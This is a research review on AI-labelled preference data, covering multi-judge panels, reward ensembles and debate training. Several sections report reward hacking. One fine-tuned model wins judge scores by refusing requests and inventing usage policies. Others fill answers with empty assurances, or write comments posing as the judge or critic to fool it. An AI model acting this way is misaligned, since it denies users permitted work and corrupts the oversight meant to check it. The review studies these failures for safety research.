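To test the whole method, the team deliberately biased three judges. One favored the first answer listed, another favored longer summaries, and the third favored text that resembled its own. The judges agreed with the "clean" labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Clean labels made up 20% of the training data, except for a comparison model trained only on clean labels. The figures below are how often the successor's output beat a fixed comparison text.

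| Task | Evaluator | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All clean labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive movie reviews | Sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summarization | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summarization | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiasing closed about 30% to 55% of the gap between mixed and fully clean labels. The gains on dialogue are uncertain because each dialogue win rate has a margin of ±1.9 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. On summarization, debiased DPO with 10% clean labels did about as well as mixing with 30%. With 5% clean labels, the gain over mixing was 2.4 points when measured with Haiku and 0.4 when measured with GPT-6 Luna.

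AI models, not people, supplied the clean labels in these experiments. A sentiment model labeled the movie reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on the other two tasks. The same models then graded the results. GPT-6 Luna, a more independent evaluator because it had no part in the training, found smaller gains. The experiments therefore show that labels from one AI model can partly undo a bias planted in another. If Haiku held a false belief, the successor would learn it from the correction.

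### Sending people the doubtful labels

Most of the AI labels in a random sample may be fine, so it is tempting to send people only the suspicious ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them:

1. GPT-4o, or the smaller GPT-4o mini, labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on these labels.
2. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one, then rank the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels. A gap near or below zero means that it does not.
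3. They flip the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, and send the next ones in the ranking to people.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with larger gaps. They leave out many of the doubtful AI labels, then repeat the process.

The team tested this on two public datasets, one of dialogues and one of Reddit post summaries. With human labels for 6% of the dialogue data, the reward model agreed with 89.6% of held-out preferences, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summary data, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen human labels to the AI labels helped far less.

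The researchers then used the reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained a model on each with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those it gave before this training. On dialogue, the model trained on the relabeled data won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels. On summaries, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.2%.

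When Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor removed doubtful AI labels, five rounds of human checks raised dialogue accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps, it reached 87.7%. This is further evidence that a few human labels, even well-chosen ones, have little effect when a developer just mixes them in with the AI labels.

Some of the "human" labels in this study were changed using a model. The team considered the original human labels noisy, so they trained a reward model on them and flipped every label that conflicted with the model's scores, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then used the altered set as the ground truth, as the simulated reviewers' answers, and as the "fully human" comparison. Successors trained on the flipped labels won more often than those trained on the originals, so the flips may have removed noise.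 But the flips also made the ground truth easier for a reward model to learn, which probably favors a method that relies on a reward model to find mistakes. The 6% to 7% figure may not hold for labels that come straight from people.

A larger concern is that this method, like an audit of only the labels a judge was unsure about, can miss systematic errors. If GPT-4o always picks a confident falsehood on some topic, the reward model may learn to do the same and give those pairs a large gap. The researchers have people check a few labels at the top of the ranking, but these make up fewer than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 dialogue pairs. That could expose a judge that has misunderstood the task but would easily miss an error confined to one topic.

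The developer also cannot use the reviewed pairs directly in the subtraction formula, because they are worse than average by design and the measured bias would be too large. To use them there, the developer would have to give every pair some chance of review and weight the results as Gao and colleagues do.

### Human verification for millions of labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort by the company Skywork AI to train reward models. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified fewer than 500,000 of them. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, so the number of new human labels was probably closer to 100,000.

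In the first stage, several AI models labeled pairs using a prompt that included up to eight similar human-verified examples. The team trained a reward model on these AI labels and tested it on the human-verified ones. They then fetched pairs similar to those where its predictions were wrong or low-confidence for the next round of labeling, and ran eight rounds in total. The second stage involved no new human labels. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it, along with the best model from the first stage and the AI judges, to decide which of the remaining labels to keep.

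In a test of a single round, filtering by AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance scored 79.0, compared with 74.2 for a version that used only AI models and a reward model.

The annotators could consult search engines and leading language models, and they had to use a search engine for claims of fact. They could not rely entirely on a model and had to make the final judgment themselves. To save time, models also checked many of the objective pairs in advance. This help seems to have been worthwhile. Reward models improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points under the full procedure. But the help also makes the human labels less independent. If the model an annotator consults makes the same factual mistake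 as the AI labeler, the annotator may confirm the mistake unless the search reveals it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also checked different labeling methods against the verified labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools agreed with the verified labels 81% of the time, and AI models with human guidance and similar examples agreed 93% of the time. The AI models aren't necessarily more accurate, since annotators had used AI tools to produce the verified labels. When people reviewed a sample from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept. Some of the other 14% will be matters of taste, but in a set of 26 million pairs, the rest could include many factual errors.

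### Did the successors become more truthful?

None of these studies measured how often a successor's statements were true. For debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues measured positive sentiment and win rates according to AI judges. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider accuracy when it labeled the dialogue data, but in the final comparison they asked Claude only which answer was more helpful and harmless while being concise. Dorner and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to study how many human labels a judge can save, but they trained no successor.

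The Skywork team came closest. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.6 on a benchmark's factuality section, compared with 69.9 for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. This shows that the reward model got better at recognizing correct answers, which is a gain in label quality. Two language models trained with it had higher average scores on four chat benchmarks than when trained with older reward models, but the team did not report whether they made fewer false statements. A reward model with better factual judgment should reduce false statements, though reinforcement learning can still exploit its remaining errors.

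## Are several AI judges more reliable than one?

Human checks are slow, so developers also try to improve the AI labels by asking several AI judges and taking a majority vote. If one judge gets a fact wrong or favors long answers, the others can outvote it, but only if they don't make the same mistake.

### What independent judges could achieve

The argument for panels goes back to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, published in 1785. Suppose that each judge chooses between two answers, is right more than half the time, and errs independently of the others. The majority then becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For an odd number k of judges who are each right with probability p,

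P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of k. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

By the same formula, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when p is below one half. A judge that is right 70% of the time overall may be right only 30% of the time on questions where the false answer sounds confident. If that is true of all nine judges, their majority is right on only 10% of those questions. Voting reduces random errors but amplifies systematic errors that most of the judges share.

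### How many votes do nine judges provide?

One way to measure the overlap is to record, for each judge, a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, and then correlate these lists for each pair of judges. Survey statisticians have a formula that converts the mean correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

If the errors are unrelated, k judges provide k votes. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, they provide one.

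Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On the main dataset the mean correlation was 0.391, so the panel provided

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Five of these judges provided the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes on average. Adding more judges with the same correlation, 0.391, could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

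The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The MNLI and SNLI datasets use this format. In a third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations for a short series of events. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

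The last column below comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates on easy, medium and hard items but votes independently of the others.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
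| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. With independent errors, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority vote more accurate.

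More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and another that gives more weight to judges with better records on questions with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated panel of independent judges. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

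Three of the four datasets test language inference, which is a very different task from judging a medical answer, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Treating the human majority as the truth also makes some of the errors debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most, and on 22 of them fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" answer. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the lowest figure came from RewardBench, which has definite answers.

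### Do different models make different mistakes?

Much larger comparisons found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing records of 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. This happened 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the second, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

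Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader. But the differences between pairs of models are informative. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after the team accounted for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Neither company had announced any connection between the models, so a developer could put both on a panel without realizing that their judgments weren't independent.

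Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would show, so two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Among 130 models, more capable models were more similar to models of about the same capability from other developers. Newer and better judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

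*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) suggests that building a judge differently may not be enough. The study compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, with fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It used 5,003 judgments that people had also made, covering essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and health advice.

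The three fast language models judged the items behind the 12 most confident errors that Jev, one of the two decision models, made on each of seven datasets. They gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and correct label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the fast models repeated 86.5% of the errors, compared with 47.9% expected. No jury made up of a decision model and the three language models was significantly more accurate than its best member.

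Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous cases. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The Decider's developers trained it using labels from an OpenAI model, so it was less independent than its design suggests. Jev's training data are undisclosed.

### Judges that favor their relatives

Shared errors also affect which models a judge rates highly. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, a model's score rose with its similarity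 to the judge. This held after the team controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

Shared errors can produce this result even if the judge isn't influenced by which company made a model. If the judge and the answering model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the "judge" usually got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company as the judge. More accurate models lost credit on questions they got right and the judge got wrong.

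Overlap between models' mistakes also affects how much a successor can learn. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the models that labeled their data. They gained more on tasks where the labeler's mistakes differed from their own, and part of this relationship remained after the team controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. The experiment measured accuracy only on checkable tasks, and each successor had only one labeler. The researchers also did not vary similarity on purpose, so tasks where two models make similar mistakes may be harder to improve on for other reasons.

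A judge can also favor a model that learned from one of its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers.
3. The three original models then acted as judges and compared the students' answers to 1,305 test questions.
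4. For each student, the team compared its win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two judges in that pairing.

If GPT-4o picks its own student as the winner 60% of the time and Gemini picks that student 40% of the time, the average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage excess for each judge's own student.

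| Pair of teachers and judges | Students based on Mistral-7B | Students based on Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect depends on the models involved, as the near-zero scores in the last row show, and on how closely the judge is related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from an older series. The older judges were also weaker, which might explain some of that drop.

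The students in these tests had copied whole answers. When the teachers supplied only preference labels and the team trained the students on them with direct preference optimization, the score was 5.2%. AI labels can therefore pass on some of a judge's preferences, though much less strongly than demonstrations do.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for this identified the right student 82% of the time. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as math. Li and colleagues' results show that a judge is a poor outside check on a successor model if a model closely related to the judge wrote the successor's training data. They don't show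 that the favored students were less truthful, because the study measured inflated win rates.

### What panels can still do

Beating the best judge is a demanding test, because a developer needs verified answers to know which judge is best. In Kohli's study, the best judge was a Qwen model on MNLI and a Claude model on SNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the average judge 67.5%, so the panel was an improvement over a judge picked at random. According to Kohli, Verga and colleagues (2024) similarly found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets, with the average judge as the comparison. For a developer who has no way to rank the judges, a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one.

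A more ambitious approach is to estimate the biases that judges share and remove them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a mixture of the answer's quality and hidden factors, such as length, that sway several judges at once. It infers these factors from how the judges' scores vary together, normally assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality, and weights the judges accordingly. With 11 to 20 small open models as judges, it reduced the scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting. The main results compare it only with other ways of combining scores, so they don't show whether it beats the best single judge.

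It is risky to assume that the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If most judges respond more to polish than to truth, the method will treat polish as quality. Shin and Sala (2026) proved in *VoirDire* that, in a simple model with one quality factor and one irrelevant factor, a developer cannot tell from the judges' scores alone which factor is which. The scores would look the same if the two factors were swapped, and collecting more unlabeled answers doesn't help.

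Their solution is to run an experiment on the judges. A program or a language model rewrites some answers, changing the formatting or length but trying to preserve what matters for the score. The same judges score both versions. Because the quality should be unchanged, any consistent shift in the scores shows that the judges are sensitive to the surface feature. The method then reduces the influence of the judges and score patterns that shift the most. In the main tests, it used 32 rewritten pairs for each type of change, plus some labeled examples for tuning. On tasks with numerical scores, eight pairs were enough for most of the gain.

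On six tasks with yes-or-no or preference labels, the method's accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below to 5.3 points above that of the best competing way of combining scores, with an average gain of 2.2 points. On LIAR2, a fake-news dataset and the task closest to truthfulness, it gained 0.8 points. A small gain there is not surprising, because rewriting an answer with headings can expose a judge's bias toward headings, but if every judge accepts the same false claim, they will still accept it in the new format.

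Letting the judges discuss a case before they vote can make them less reliable. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge kept its verdict after the two answers swapped places. For one open model, the rate fell from 77% to 70% after one round of debate with a copy of itself, and to 59% with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree, which may have led the judge to change sound verdicts as well as unsound ones. A final judge that read several independent verdicts before writing its own was less biased than a single judge.

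### Keeping only unanimous labels

Developers can also use a panel as a filter, training only on labels that every judge supports. On Kohli's MNLI items, this would have cut the error rate from 28% to 9% but discarded 68% of the labels.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used such a filter in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* to build training data for a model that scores grammar corrections. Three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, compared pairs of corrections, and the team kept a pair only if all three preferred the same correction. Four people then reviewed 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. At least three of the four agreed on a winner for 31 of the kept pairs, and the AI label matched their choice on 24 of these (77.4%). For the discarded pairs, it matched on 11 of 19 (57.9%).

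The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that people reached a consensus more often on the kept pairs (62% against 38%), which suggests that the filter mainly selects easier cases. Even among those, nearly a quarter of the unanimous labels went against the human consensus.

A filter that keeps only unanimous labels can't remove errors that all the judges share. Suppose a panel's majority is wrong on 150 of 1,000 labels. All the judges make the same mistake on 50 of these and are split on the other 100. If the filter discards 300 split labels, including those 100, 50 of the remaining 700 are wrong. The error rate falls from 15% to about 7%, but unanimous errors rise from 5% to about 7% of the labels, and the successor sees fewer of the difficult cases that might have counteracted them. Humans can still find such errors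 by checking a random sample of unanimous labels, as in the method of Gao and colleagues.

### Which differences between judges help?

Using models from different developers lowers the correlation between judges' errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Family matters more for favoritism toward students, and Li and colleagues' results support excluding judges closely related to the model that wrote the training data.

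Weaker models share fewer of their errors, but they also make more of them. A developer who picks judges only for low correlation between their errors could end up with a less accurate panel.

Kohli also varied the prompt wording, the order of the permitted answers and the amount of randomness in the output. None of these made a noticeable difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94. But Kohli applied each change to all nine judges at once, so the experiment did not test giving each judge a different prompt or role. Developers who give one model several personas and count them as several judges are assuming that the different roles add effective votes.

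People appear to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, though the estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable. Mixed panels of people and models therefore look promising. Judges fine-tuned for particular subjects do too, but Kohli leaves both as open questions. Giving judges different information is another plausible way to make them more independent. A judge that can look up a date can avoid a mistake that the others have all memorized as fact, but in the experiments of Kohli and of Rao and Callison-Burch, every judge worked from essentially the same material. All of these measurements also cover only how judges rate existing answers. A successor model trained to score well with the panel may learn to produce the answers that its members misjudge together.

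## Does training against several judges, or a judge with a critic, keep a model truthful?

Even if a judge rarely makes a particular mistake on existing answers, training can teach the successor to produce mainly answers that trigger it, because those answers are rewarded. Using several judges, or adding a critic that argues against each answer, might make such mistakes harder to exploit.

### Why a good test score can mislead

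Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a standard formula for the best result that reinforcement learning can reach with a given scorer. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller λ lets training pursue the score harder.

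Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Another 39% of its answers are wrong in ways that the judge recognizes, and the last 1% are wrong but include a false claim that the model checked official records. The judge gives the correct answers a score of 1, the recognizably wrong ones 0, and the last group 1.5 because of the false claim. The judge would look excellent on random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from this model, since it would choose the right one 97.5% of the time.

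| Penalty (λ) | Average score | Correct | Wrong, recognizable | Wrong, convincing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.62 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 1.04 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 29% | 0% | 71% |

The average score rises with each row of the table, while accuracy improves at first and then collapses. A developer who cannot check the answers would see the score rise but would miss the drop in accuracy.

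In work at Meta, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between judges' test results and their effects in training, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some of these judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others gave the score directly. On 738 test examples, the two kinds differed much less after this training than before it. But when the judges supplied the training rewards, successors trained with the direct judges got rising scores from those judges and falling scores from gpt-oss, while successors trained with the reasoning judges got very high scores from gpt-oss.

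One of these successors, based on Llama-3.1-8B, earned its high scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declaring its own refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The invented policies are false, yet a panel of gpt-oss, GPT-4.1 and the training judge would probably have rewarded them. That panel would not have been very diverse, since gpt-oss and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and the training judge learned from one of them.

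### Averaging several reward models

The simplest panel for training is an ensemble, which averages the scores that several reward models give each answer. If one of five reward models mistakenly gave the convincing wrong answers in the example above a score of 1.5, and the other four gave them 0, those answers would average 0.3. Even with λ at 0.1, they would then make up fewer than 1 in 50,000 answers. If all five models made the same mistake, the average would stay at 1.5 and the table would not change.

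Experiments at Google showed both effects. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two that came from different pretrained copies chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

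The team then used reward models to choose the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the summarizing model's ordinary output. It preferred the summaries chosen by a single reward model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensemble also did better in reinforcement learning, where training against it least often lowered the larger model's scores.

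The ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly half of the successor's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length.

In a third task, which is closer to truthfulness, the reward models scored whether a source document supported a summary. All of them gave higher scores to short summaries, and the successor learned to write less and leave out numbers. A model can make fewer false statements this way without learning any more facts, so a developer who measures only the share of true statements may mistake a loss of information for progress. The ensembles improved results only slightly on this task.

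A more recent comparison also found that ensembles can be improved on. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained a small chat model against a single reward model, against ensembles of four, and against its own design, which merges several specialized parts into one reward model. A larger reward model supplied the reference score. With the single reward model, this score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged design, it peaked higher, declined less, and was generally above the ensembles' scores. However, the reference score predicts preferences rather than truth. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have missed errors that they all shared.

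### What more judges can and cannot fix

Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple proved a result that explains this pattern. They treat n reward models as random draws from a population of possible reward models and average their scores.

- If the population's average score for every answer is correct, the true quality of the successor's answers approaches what training with a perfect scorer would achieve. The expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so four times as many reward models roughly halve the limit on the gap.
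- If the population has a common bias, the successor approaches the one that training on the biased average would produce. More reward models make this outcome more certain.

A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many judges are enough. The 1/√n factor is multiplied by a constant that can grow very quickly as λ shrinks. For scores between −1 and 1 and λ at 0.1, the paper's worst-case value for part of this constant is e^20 / 0.1, or nearly five billion. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible solution for the averaged score, and the paper includes no experiments with ensembles.

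It is a strong assumption that AI judges' average scores are correct, given how often judges from different companies made the same mistakes in Kohli's tests. The theorem covers reward models whose scores a developer averages, but the reasoning should also apply to language models acting as judges.

### A crowd of evaluators

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such a panel on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They first had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own solutions. They asked the model "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers.

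When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found solution templates that most of the evaluators rated highly. This happened even though the rewards were averaged as logarithms, which lets a single low rating reduce the average sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 31%.

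The evaluators were small, and one of them was the model in training, so a stronger panel might have lasted longer. But exploits can also work on judges outside the training setup. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3 models trained on the same math problems without reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat, and the errors carried over to judges from other model families.

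Both experiments measured only whether math answers were correct. In separate runs with a single evaluator instead of the crowd, Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by showing the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts, which kept accuracy nearly stable.

### Adding a critic

A critic can give a judge new information without anyone supplying true answers, by pointing out a mistake the judge would have missed. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI models. Two models argue in front of a judge, and the winner gets a reward. The hope is that a flaw in a false answer is easier to point out than to hide.

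Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind in a study from August 2026. Their task was competition-style math with known answers, which they used only to measure the results. Training worked as follows:

1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, in the role of "Alice", reasons privately about a problem and then writes a solution with a final answer.
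2. The same model, in the role of "Bob", reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favor of the solution, and Bob's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

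The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training. One comparison version had no Bob, and another replaced the judge with the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | With further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
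| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

That gain is only two percentage points, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but its appendix says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

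Accuracy did not fall afterward, which is the more useful result because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and training should stop.

To see why accuracy fell without the critic, the team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Unlike simple agreement, it is near 0 for a judge that approves nearly everything at random.

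With the judge alone, the coefficient fell steadily. Alice learned to write comments that posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, the coefficient held up for much longer, and Alice did not develop the same tricks, though in some solutions she still took shortcuts or declared a problem flawed.

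The team weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. A critique helped this judge less than it helped the normal one, but letting Alice reply to Bob brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a critic. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

Other changes did not help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In early tests, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic.

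### What the critic learns

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, the critiques grew longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy collapsed in these early runs. The team therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words worked about equally well. This fix is fragile, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. According to the paper, hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

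Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen3 model on an easier set of math problems with a weaker judge. Accuracy rose in both studies, but in the Wells study the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why the Wells team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Because the two studies differ in their models, problems and rules, comparing them cannot show which difference kept the judge reliable in the Kenton study but not in the Wells study.

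Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because reinforcement learning mostly compares answers to the same problem. If a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher average reward. The training signal disappears only when the critic wins regardless of the solution, as Bob nearly did without a word limit.

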